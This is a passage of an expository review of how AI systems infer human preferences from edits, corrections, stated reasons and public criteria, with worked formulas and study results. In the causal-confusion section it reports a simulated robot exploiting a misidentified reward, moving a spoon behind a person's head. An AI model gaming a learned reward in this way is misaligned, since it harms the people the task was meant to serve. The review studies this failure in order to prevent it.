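$$v(y') - v(y) \ge c \times \text{distance}(y, y')$$

If the person leaves $y$ alone, no change within their reach was worth its cost.

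Count each changed feature as a distance of 1. Reply A is worth $w_f + w_d$ to the annotator, and cutting the detail turns it into reply C, which is worth $w_f$. Her edit therefore implies

$$w_f - (w_f + w_d) \ge c, \quad \text{so} \quad w_d \le -c$$

Her earlier choice of A over B showed that $w_f + w_d > 0$, so $w_f$ must be greater than $c$. Five sets of weights explained that choice equally well, but only $(2, -1)$ also explains the edit, and only if $c$ is at most 1. A comparison between A and C would have shown that she dislikes detail, but not how much, and the developer would have had to think of showing her C.

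Leaving A alone would have revealed less, because it implies only that $w_d \ge -c$, which fits someone who loves detail as well as someone who mildly dislikes it. Not editing suggests that the annotator is nearly satisfied if an edit takes one click, but it is very weak evidence of that if an edit means rewriting a paragraph on a phone.

The developer rarely knows how burdensome a person finds editing ($c$). Someone who cared twice as much about the result and found editing twice as burdensome would make the same edits, so edits show how strongly people feel only relative to that burden. Someone who rarely edits may care less than others or may just be busier.

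The final text also depends on which draft the annotator starts from. Suppose $w_d = -0.5$ and $c = 1$. She will leave the detail in if she starts from A and leave it out if she starts from C. A developer who treated the final text as her ideal reply would conclude that she wants the detail in the first case and doesn't want it in the second.

### Learning from small improvements

Researchers studied this kind of feedback well before chatbots. In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced, a system proposes something and the user returns a somewhat better version. If $\phi$ lists the features of each version, the system updates its estimate of the user's weights by

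$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\text{corrected}) - \phi(\text{original})$$

When the annotator changes A to C, the features go from $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$. The estimated weight on detail falls by 1 and the weight on frankness stays the same.

The corrections don't have to be perfect. If each one closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the proposal and the best option, the average shortfall after $T$ rounds is at most

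$$\frac{2R\,\lVert w^* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $w^*$ is the true weights and $R$ limits the size of the feature lists. Four times as many corrections halve the bound. But the bound concerns the quality of the proposals, not the accuracy of the weights. A system can make good proposals while being wrong about features that rarely affect which option is best.

To check that real behaviour can supply such corrections, Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who had used Google to answer questions. They moved the results that the students clicked to the top of the list and compared the new ranking with the original, using relevance judgments from five assessors. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. The researchers constructed these corrections from real students' clicks, but their tests of the learning algorithm used simulated users,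 whose preferences came from existing relevance labels and film ratings.

Pushing a robot is a more literal kind of correction. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it onto a better path. Their response model says that a corrected path $\xi'$ is more likely the more reward $R$ it earns and the less it departs from the robot's path $\xi$:

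$$P(\xi' \mid \xi) \propto e^{R(\xi') - \lambda \lVert \xi' - \xi \rVert^2}$$

This is an effort model in which people can make mistakes and effort grows with the square of the distance. The researchers approximated the model so that the robot could respond in real time. The approximation removed the effort term from the update, leaving the coactive rule with an adjustable step size. The robot learns from how the push changed the path's features, but not from the fact that the change was worth the effort. Under either version of the rule, the robot doesn't update when a person makes no correction, although the effort model treats silence as weak evidence of satisfaction.

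People also push clumsily. Someone who moves the cup closer to the table may tilt it by accident, and the robot may learn that they like tilted cups. Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that a push had changed most. In an experiment with 12 people, this gave more accurate weights when both the cup's height and its angle needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the method was better at leaving the angle unchanged but learned the height less accurately. In an earlier experiment with ten people, participants used less force and spent less time correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that returned to its original path. In both experiments, the researchers chose the goals and showed participants the path they should aim for.

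A system can also misread an intentional correction if it has no feature for what the person cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) points out that coactive learning assumes the system already has all the relevant features. If our annotator cuts a detailed paragraph because it is condescending, a system whose only features are frankness and detail will infer that she dislikes detail. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) estimates how well a robot's existing features explain a push, so that the robot can avoid learning from pushes that those features explain badly.

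### Learning from edited drafts

Language models can describe the preference behind an edit in words, so nobody has to list the features in advance. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces a framework based on this idea, called PRELUDE. For each new document, its algorithm finds similar earlier ones, combines the preferences it inferred from them and adds the result to the drafting instructions. If the user then edits the draft substantially, a language model infers a new description that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points". If the user changes little or nothing, the algorithm treats this as approval and keeps the description it used.

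In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the user, with preferences the researchers had written in advance. For emails about personal problems, for example, the preferred style was informal, conversational and short, with no closing. Across 200 documents, the best versions of the algorithm reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning.

A developer who picks the version of a system whose output needs the least editing may pick one that is worse at identifying the true preference. Gao and colleagues also checked whether each inferred description was closer to the true preference than to the preferences for other types of document. On emails, the version that needed the least editing passed 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version needed about 50% more editing but passed 49% of the time. The results varied considerably between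 runs, and the test depended on an automatic measure of similarity.

In a follow-up, three real people also edited summaries, again following preferences the researchers had given them. They left 60% of the algorithm's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those from a system that had been told the preferences.

A newer approach trains the language model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that developers can use the same edit as a demonstration of what to write, as a preference for the edited text over the draft, or as a cost that measures how bad the draft was. Their theory assumes that

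$$\frac{P(\text{edit } y \text{ into } y')}{P(\text{edit } y' \text{ into } y)} = \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)}$$

where $\pi^*(y)$ is the probability that an ideal model would write $y$. Edits then give preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the expected amount of editing as a negative score. By this standard, the best reply is largely the one that people edit least, so a serious error that nobody notices costs nothing.

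Misra and colleagues used language models to simulate users with preferences from the PRELUDE experiments. Thorough users fixed everything that conflicted with their preferences, while partial users fixed a random selection of the conflicts. The table shows how much editing later drafts needed, relative to their length. Thorough users edited the drafts in every test, whether the training data came from thorough or partial users.

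| How the developer used the edits | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| As demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| As preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| As both, in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models according to cost | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

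When users fixed only some of a summary's faults, their edits were almost useless as demonstrations, presumably because the model learned to reproduce the faults that remained. Treating the edits as preferences avoids assuming that the edited text is ideal, but when users were thorough, it made summaries worse than no training did. No method did best throughout. Learning directly from the cost was too difficult to implement, so the researchers used the cost only to choose between trained models.

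Real people may be harder to learn from than these partial users, who chose at random which faults to fix and so, with enough edits, would eventually have fixed every kind. If a person always leaves the same faults because they are tedious to fix or hard to notice, the developer can't learn about those faults from that person's edits, however many there are.

### Whose opinion does an edit express?

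People wrote the edits in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset collected from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. One group commented on chatbots' replies, and a separate group edited the replies to address the comments. The main set covers edits to about 14,500 replies. Because the editors' job was to act on other people's criticism, a good edit may not be evidence of what the editor would have preferred.

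Early in the project, many editors ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues classed these as bad edits, had people redo the work, and trained a reward model to score the new versions higher. That makes sense for teaching a model to follow feedback, but a developer who wanted to learn the editors' own values might have been more interested in the rejected edits.

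The rejected edits may also reflect the editors' wish to finish quickly. They shortened replies by an average of 122 characters, whereas good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because deleting text is easier than writing it. This difference in effort can make people's values look one-sided. Suppose half of all annotators value detail at 2 and the other half at −2, and that, on the same scale, the effort of cutting it is 0.5 and the effort of writing it is 3. Those who dislike detail will cut it from A, but those who like it won't add it to C. Every edit would remove detail, although the annotators are evenly divided. Under the equation that Misra and colleagues assume, these edits would imply a general preference for brevity.

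Wang and colleagues also left out replies that most annotators considered unhelpful, because an editor would have had to rewrite them completely, and used only comments from the three annotators whose ratings agreed most. The data therefore contain few of the strongest objections and few dissenting ones.

One chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a test with difficult prompts, rose from 85.0 to 87.0 when models trained on the comments and edits criticised and revised its replies. In a simpler version of the system, an editing model scored 86.4 when trained with the comments and 84.5 when trained without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so this is weak evidence that the comments contained something the edits did not.

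### What doctors leave in a draft

Doctors who use AI to draft messages to patients have strong professional reasons to correct mistakes, so they are a good test of whether leaving a draft unedited signals approval. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians dealt with 18 patient messages and AI-written draft replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. A summary from epocrates reports that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without edits. All but one sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. The physicians more likely missed the errors than wanted their patients to receive false information, and a developer who treated the unedited drafts as approved would have trained the model to repeat those errors.

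*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, points out that omissions may be even easier to miss, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. An edit history may therefore contain more evidence about unwanted detail than about missing detail.

A draft may have no edits because nobody used it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts available to them. The system had also written drafts for messages that never received a reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the research team, says in Today's Hospitalist that changing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch.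 If doctors respond by discarding such drafts, the edit history will leave out the ones they disliked most.

Drafts can also influence what people write. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues in which access to AI drafts led physicians to send significantly longer replies. In some examples, physicians changed the substance of a draft but kept its pleasantries, and some physicians found the drafts' tone overly nice. The drafts may have changed the physicians' idea of a good reply, which psychologists call anchoring. Or the physicians may have thought the extra sentences weren't worth deleting, like the annotator who leaves the detail in A but would not add it to C. We can't tell from the final messages which explanation is right.

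The edits that doctors do make are often about facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined AI-written notes from 200 appointments. The most common edits concerned orders such as lab tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), while only 7.2% concerned the style of the language. A doctor who corrects a dose shows what the right dose is and that accuracy matters, but reveals little about how to weigh accuracy against other goals. The low share for style may mean that doctors liked the style, or that they spent their limited time on more serious problems.

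### Corrections in conversation

Chatbot users usually correct a reply by writing another message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every follow-up message in 109 real conversations and found feedback in more than half of the later messages. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues used. It reports that about 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% contained negative feedback. The definitions probably explain much of the difference, because Liu and colleagues also counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information. A message such as "Could you label the y-axis?" can count as a correction or as a new request, depending on the definition.

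Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini write new replies, either using the user's complaint or starting again from the original request. A reward model given the complaint rated the reply based on it higher only 48% of the time, compared with 19% for one that wasn't given the complaint. Smaller models trained on the replies based on complaints usually scored higher on short questions than models trained on the replies written from scratch, but lower on longer, more complex ones.

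In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such evaluations underestimate what corrections contribute. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations and had two models revise the original reply, with and without the user's correction. A judge model decided whether each revision addressed the user's complaint. The correction raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for a Gemini model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller Qwen model.

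Some of this improvement is almost automatic, because the judge checked for a change that had been requested for only one of the revisions. The judge's decisions on these conversations also agreed only weakly with human ones (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). On artificial errors, where the agreement was 0.81, simulated corrections raised one success rate from 86% to 96% and another from 43% to 78%. The users' messages therefore probably contained information that the models could not work out by themselves.

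The judge often failed to identify the better revision when it was given only the original request. Among real cases where only the revision based on the correction had solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. If developers use such a judge to choose which corrections to learn from, they may discard the ones that contain new information.

Deciding which corrections to keep also involves a normative assumption. *WildReward* treats a complaint as unjustified if the chatbot was right to refuse a sensitive request, which is a judgment about what the user should have wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% of corrections that a language model classified as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. This filter would exclude the correction of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Excluding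 it is reasonable when training one model for everyone, but the vegan request may reveal more about that person's values than a correction to the cooking time would.

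## What does a stated reason add to a choice?

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they want. One cause is causal confusion, in which the model relies on a feature that merely accompanied what people wanted in the training data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the problem with simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. The researchers trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons between clips, in which a computer chose the better clip according to a known reward. The model picked the better clip in 97.6% of new comparisons. But a robot that learned from the model's scores succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot that learned from the known reward.

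Most of the clips showed the spoon approaching from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position. A low value means the spoon is close to the mouth only while the spoon is in front of the face. Past the mouth the value turns negative, so the robot could score higher by moving the spoon behind the person's head. In another task, scratching an itch, the reward model was 92.8% accurate, but the robot succeeded 1% of the time instead of 97%.

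A person who said "because the food reached her mouth" might have prevented the mistake. Testing the model on more clips of the same kind would not have exposed it.

### What "because it was frank" rules out

Suppose the annotator who picked the frank, detailed reply A over reply B adds "because it was frank". What we can infer about her weights depends on the response model we assume for stated reasons.

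A cautious reading is that frankness counted in A's favour, so $w_f > 0$. That rules out the quarter of the remaining directions in which she dislikes frankness and leaves three of the five candidates from the original table. A much stronger reading is that anything she didn't mention is irrelevant to her, so $w_d = 0$ as well, which leaves only one candidate.

The stronger reading is risky because someone explaining why she picked A need not mention what she disliked about it. The annotator who cut the detail from A had weights of $(2, -1)$. She could truthfully say she picked A because it was frank. A developer who concluded from this that she didn't mind detail might keep sending her A, even though C is worth twice as much to her.

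A third possibility is that people usually name the feature that contributed most, but sometimes name another. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use this rule to generate artificial reasons. The chance of naming a feature grows exponentially with its contribution to the difference between the options. For the choice of A over B, this gives

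$$P(\text{"frank"}) = \frac{e^{w_f}}{e^{w_f} + e^{w_d}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_f - w_d)}}$$

The last column of the table shows how likely each candidate would be after one such reason if all five were equally likely before.

| What the annotator cares about | $(w_f, w_d)$ | Chance of saying "frank" after picking A | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 20% |
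| Frankness only | (1, 0) | 73% | 29% |
| Detail only | (0, 1) | 27% | 11% |
| Frankness, and dislikes detail | (2, −1) | 95% | 38% |
| Detail, and dislikes frankness | (−1, 2) | 5% | 2% |

Under this model, the most likely candidate given the reason is the one who dislikes detail, so the reason doesn't suggest that detail is irrelevant. Repeated choices between A and B would show only that the weights add up to 1. If the person also named frankness after 95% of those choices, that would show that $w_f$ exceeds $w_d$ by 3, and only $(2, -1)$ fits both results. This assumes that people know what moved them, which is a separate question.

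### Swapping what nobody mentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, turn reasons into training data in two ways. Their main example is choosing mushrooms, which differ in features such as colour, shape and smell. Besides asking which of two mushrooms someone prefers, they ask whose colour the person prefers, whose shape and so on. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss} = (1-\beta) \times \text{penalty on whole mushrooms} + \beta \times \text{penalty on single features}$$

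Both penalties are the usual negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability, but the feature penalty applies it to each feature's contribution to the score. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 worked best. The feature penalty requires the score to be a sum of separate parts, which isn't always realistic. Peng and colleagues point out that someone may prefer a football to a basketball without having any preference about bounciness, colour or size.

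The other addition uses the features people don't mention. Participants describe which features mattered to their choice, and the method assumes that the rest made no difference. It then swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options and keeps the same winner. Suppose our annotator picks A, $(1,1)$, over B, $(0,0)$, and mentions only frankness. Swapping the detail values gives a new training pair in which the frank, brief reply C, $(1,0)$, beats the evasive, detailed reply D, $(0,1)$. The developer thus infers from her choice and her reason that she prefers C to D, though she has seen neither.

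The new pair implies that $w_f > w_d$. Combined with her original choice, it puts $w_d$ somewhere between $-w_f$ and $w_f$, which still allows her to dislike detail. Training on just these two pairs would lose that possibility, though. The total penalty is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_f + w_d)}} - \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_f - w_d)}}$$

and for any given $w_f$ it is lowest when $w_d = 0$.

Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair. Filling in every possible value, including a smell that neither mushroom has, would assume that the person never cares about smell, rather than that it made no difference here. Even this narrower swap can multiply a mistake. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination produces 31 new pairs, all based on the same guess about what the person left out.

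In simulations where every answer was correct, the full method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary training to learn an accurate reward. The advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered, which makes sense because the method then had the most irrelevant features to swap. The method was also tested on 20 sets of preferences about flights, using descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. GPT-4 read each description and listed the features that mattered. The method again learned faster, even from descriptions as untidy as "more stops good, but long length of stops bad".

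Finally, 36 people, in three groups of 12, each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Reasons helped here too, especially when few features mattered. People who compared every feature took longer and found it harder to describe their preferences than people who made only ordinary choices. People who compared every feature and also wrote descriptions had more to do but reported no such difficulty, which may be chance with groups this small. The researchers had also taught participants which mushrooms to value and how to score them, so participants could look up the reason for a choice instead of working out what they cared about.

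### Making the stated reason explain the choice

Swapping is hard with text. Peng and colleagues note that a developer can't easily exchange the toxicity of two replies and leave everything else the same. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, needs neither swaps nor a list of features. A neural network turns each clip of a robot's behaviour into a list of numbers, $\phi$. A language model turns the description of the task into another list, $\theta$, and the stated reason into a third, $\psi$. The reward of a clip is $\phi \cdot \theta$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The method then splits each clip's list into a part that lies along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

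$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert \psi \rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part contributes its own share of the reward, $r_{\parallel}$ and $r_{\perp}$. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the stricter version of the method minimises

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\parallel}(A) - r_{\parallel}(B))}} + \lambda \big(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2$$

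plus a term that stops $r_{\parallel}$ from taking over the whole reward. The logarithm makes the stated reason explain the choice, and the square makes the two clips equally good in every other respect. In our example, the two shares would be $w_f f$ and $w_d d$, and the squared term would be $w_d^2$, which pushes the weight on detail to zero. A looser version only asks the stated reason to make more difference than everything else. For the annotator, its main terms are the same two logarithms that came out of swapping the detail.

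To test for causal confusion, Hwang and colleagues had a simulated robot handle the larger of two cubes. During training, that cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. They swapped the colours for the test. They used 1,000 comparisons per task and averaged the results over three runs. With the original colours, every method chose the right clip at least 94% of the time.

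| Method | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Shared reward model, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Shared reward model that also learns to score the reason | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Telling the model the right feature barely helped on its own. Most of the improvement came from requiring the stated reason alone to explain the choice, which treats unmentioned features as irrelevant. Removing that constraint from ReCouPLe lowered its average accuracy with swapped colours from 87% to 73%. The constraint was correct here because only size mattered.

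It did less well when reasons varied. In another test, background colour predicted the preferred clip during training, and the reasons named four or five different aspects of the robot's behaviour. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, a shared model without reasons was right 37% of the time on one task and 23% on the other. The stricter version scored 71% and 76%, and the looser one 79% and 90%.

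No person wrote any of these reasons. In the cube test, a script attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to every comparison, so 1,000 reasons contained no more information about values than one. Accuracy on the picking task was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, but this is less impressive given that the reasons were identical. In the background test, the researchers drew the reasons from the true reward. The experiments show that the method can use correct reasons, but not how well it would work with the ones people give. A real annotator might say that a reply "didn't talk down to the patient", and the model may have no direction corresponding to that.

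### Reasons that a language model writes

For chatbots, it is much cheaper to have a language model write the reasons. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, showed a model two replies and the winner, asked it to explain the preference and added the explanation to training. Their loss is

$$\text{loss} = \text{DPO loss} - \gamma \log \pi(\text{reason} \mid \text{prompt, replies, winner})$$

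where DPO is direct preference optimization and $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training would write that reason. The model learns to favour the winning reply and also to explain why it won. Unlike ReCouPLe, the method doesn't force the reason to account for the choice.

The researchers used up to 12,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, with GPT-4o as the judge. On one dataset, Orca, ordinary training needed about 9,000 comparisons to beat the starting model 60% of the time. Training with reasons reached that rate with 3,000 and eventually passed 66%. The model trained with reasons also wrote far shorter replies, averaging 364 rather than 2,021 characters or tokens, and answered slightly more trivia questions correctly (35.7% against 34.9%).

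These gains can't come from new information about what an annotator values. The model that wrote the reasons was given only the replies and the winner, so it would have written the same explanation for anyone who made that choice. For our annotator's choice of A, it might generate "because it was frank", whether she cared about frankness or only about detail. A generated reason therefore doesn't narrow the feasible set any further than the choice already did. It can add information the model already had about what people usually like, such as clear and concise answers. That may be useful for training a chatbot for everyone, but it could also replace an annotator's unusual reason with a common one.

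Just and colleagues tested whether the content of the reasons mattered. A model trained on shuffled reasons, each describing the wrong pair of replies, won less than 1% of comparisons against a model trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10%. So the method needs reasons that fit the replies, but a plausible guess fits them too. The models may also have lost because training on irrelevant explanations damaged them. Reasons from three different language models gave similar improvements, as we would expect if the benefit comes from knowledge that the models share.

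Reasons can improve training even when another method works just as well without them. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators compared an agent's behaviour under different training methods without knowing which was which. Adding reasons raised the agent's win rate from 33% to 65% in one setting and from 23% to 67% in another. But a regularization term alone, which constrains the reward model without using reasons, raised it to 68% and 82%. Using both was no better than regularization alone.

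### Do human reasons contain something more?

One large collection of human reasons is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for which more than 6,400 annotators compared replies and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. The rules prohibited them from using language models. The dataset covers 40,476 pairs of replies, including pairs about science and code that went to specialists.

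Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used reasons from the HelpSteer3 project to train reward models that write an explanation before giving a verdict. They had GPT-5 break each reason into separate points and measured how many of them each model also made. Even the best models made about 40%. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The annotator preferred the reply that named the game and kept to the limit. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same reply, but for its emoji and clear labels.

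During training, the researchers gave the model a score for matching the annotators' points, which counted only if its verdict was right. The control model was rewarded only for the right verdict.

| | Right verdicts only | Right verdicts and human reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on two tests, smaller model | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| Average accuracy on two tests, larger model | 80.3% | 84.6% |
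| Human points recovered, HelpSteer3 | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human points recovered, creative writing | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Before training, the model had recovered 25.1% of the points on HelpSteer3 and 23.9% on creative writing. Rewarding only right verdicts therefore made its reasons less like people's, even as it learned to agree with their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters when a reward model is used to train a chatbot. The share of right verdicts with the wrong reasons helped to predict how well that training would work, beyond what the reward model's accuracy predicted.

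This is the best evidence that human reasons improve reward models, but it is weaker evidence about values. The control model had no reasons, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from what people contributed or would come from any sensible explanation. *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports gains of up to 6.2 points on data from HelpSteer3-Preference after training on pairs of model-written explanations. Both explanations in each pair had reached the right verdict, but one was ranked above the other. The models and tests differ, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable, but gains of about this size evidently don't require human reasons. A better test would use the same choices three times: with the annotators' own reasons, with generated reasons, and with the annotators' reasons shuffled between pairs.

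Filtering also probably removed matters of taste from the human reasons. HelpSteer3-Preference leaves out pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, partly because the task may have been too subjective. Wang, Liu and colleagues then discarded generic subjective statements and kept points that cited concrete evidence. The remaining reasons were well suited to teaching a model to check a word limit or find a bug. On creative writing, with different annotators, training with reasons raised the share of points the model recovered by only 1.4 percentage points over the untrained model.

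Instructions also influence the reasons people write. The guidelines for the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to concentrate on substance. In their justifications, 90.1% mentioned factors close to the project's own rating criteria, such as correctness, while 5.9% mentioned style. The annotators may have ignored style when choosing, or they may have left it out of their explanations.

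### Asking about the feature in doubt

A system can ask about the feature it is unsure of instead of waiting for a useful reason. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In the researchers' model, each feature affects behaviour only through the product of how much the person values it and how much attention they pay to it, so the demonstrations look the same whichever of the two is zero.

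Their robot looks for features that vary more in a person's demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them, and a language model removes those that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then says what it is uncertain about, for example the distance to a laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test. Demonstrations given without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those given after people saw the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016.

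Much of this difference came from how the researchers analysed the demonstrations. After an explanation, they assumed that people had attended to the feature the robot named, so they gave that feature more weight in the analysis. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the extra weight in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The assumption was reasonable, since participants said they had concentrated on the named feature. But the demonstrations alone did not clearly contain better information.

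In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks people to choose between two paths. It keeps what it learned about features that the person demonstrated well, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and picks pairs of paths that differ in the neglected features. In simulations, this beat the standard way of choosing questions by 13% after five questions. In a study with another 12 people, choosing questions this way and explaining what to focus on both significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and the two worked best together. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. In both studies, however, the researchers told participants what to value and told the robot which feature was in doubt.

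Focusing on one feature can also hurt learning. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward then got worse as the robot asked more questions. The simulated people answered as if nothing else mattered, so the robot learned about the neglected feature but not how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

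The same would happen with our annotator. If asked to compare A and B on detail alone, she would tend to pick B because she dislikes detail. A developer who forgot the instruction would conclude that $w_f + w_d < 0$, which contradicts her original choice. A developer using the right response model would conclude only that $w_d < 0$. Her original choice of A shows that she would put up with the detail to get a frank reply.

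## Do criteria written by the public predict what people prefer?

Besides giving reasons for a particular choice, people can write criteria for any reply to a question. A criterion states what a reply should do or avoid, such as "tell the patient how serious the illness is". We can check it against replies its writer has never seen, and so test whether it predicts what people prefer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran this test for OpenAI on questions where people's values were likely to conflict.

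### From 15,000 criteria to a score

About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 invented prompts on subjects such as politics, fairness and sex. For each prompt, they ranked four replies that a language model had written to represent different opinions about the best answer. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated.

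The researchers used language models to remove criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". That left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, which they released in two sets. The full set contains all of them, an average of 15.4 per prompt. For the core set, a language model, with human review, reworded the criteria so that meeting any of them counted in a reply's favour, and merged duplicates. It then chose up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that did not conflict with each other.

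One prompt was about the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". In the full set, one criterion limits the reply to economic advantages, with no moral or religious comment unless the user asks for it. Another requires Islamic context, and a third requires the drawbacks for women. No reply can satisfy all three. The core set requires a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. This removes the conflict partly by favoring one side, because someone who wanted only the economics would object to the mention of gender equality.

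A reply's score on the full set is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum over criteria met of } \bar{r} \times n^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable sum}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is a criterion's average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 4 on average adds 4 × 2 = 8 to the sum, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 8. If half of the 16 give a criterion 10 and the other half give it −10, it adds nothing, although everyone feels strongly about it. The score on the core set is simply the share of criteria that the reply meets.

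### Testing the scores on new replies

The participants had seen the original replies before they rated or wrote any criteria, so Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study with new replies to 140 of the prompts. The 982 participants, 685 from the first study and 297 new ones from 31 countries, ranked three replies to each prompt. One was the crowd's favourite from the first study, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of that favourite. One rewrite incorporated up to three of the criteria, and the other was meant only to be clearer and more helpful.

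| How often the scores were right | Full set | Core set |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's choice between two new replies | A little over 60% | A little over 60% |
| The crowd's ordering of two new replies | 75% | 76% |
| The crowd's ordering of two original replies | 61% | 58% |

The scores predicted new participants' choices about as well as returning participants' choices, so the criteria don't only describe the people who supplied them. When two replies had similar scores, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were much more reliable when the scores were far apart.

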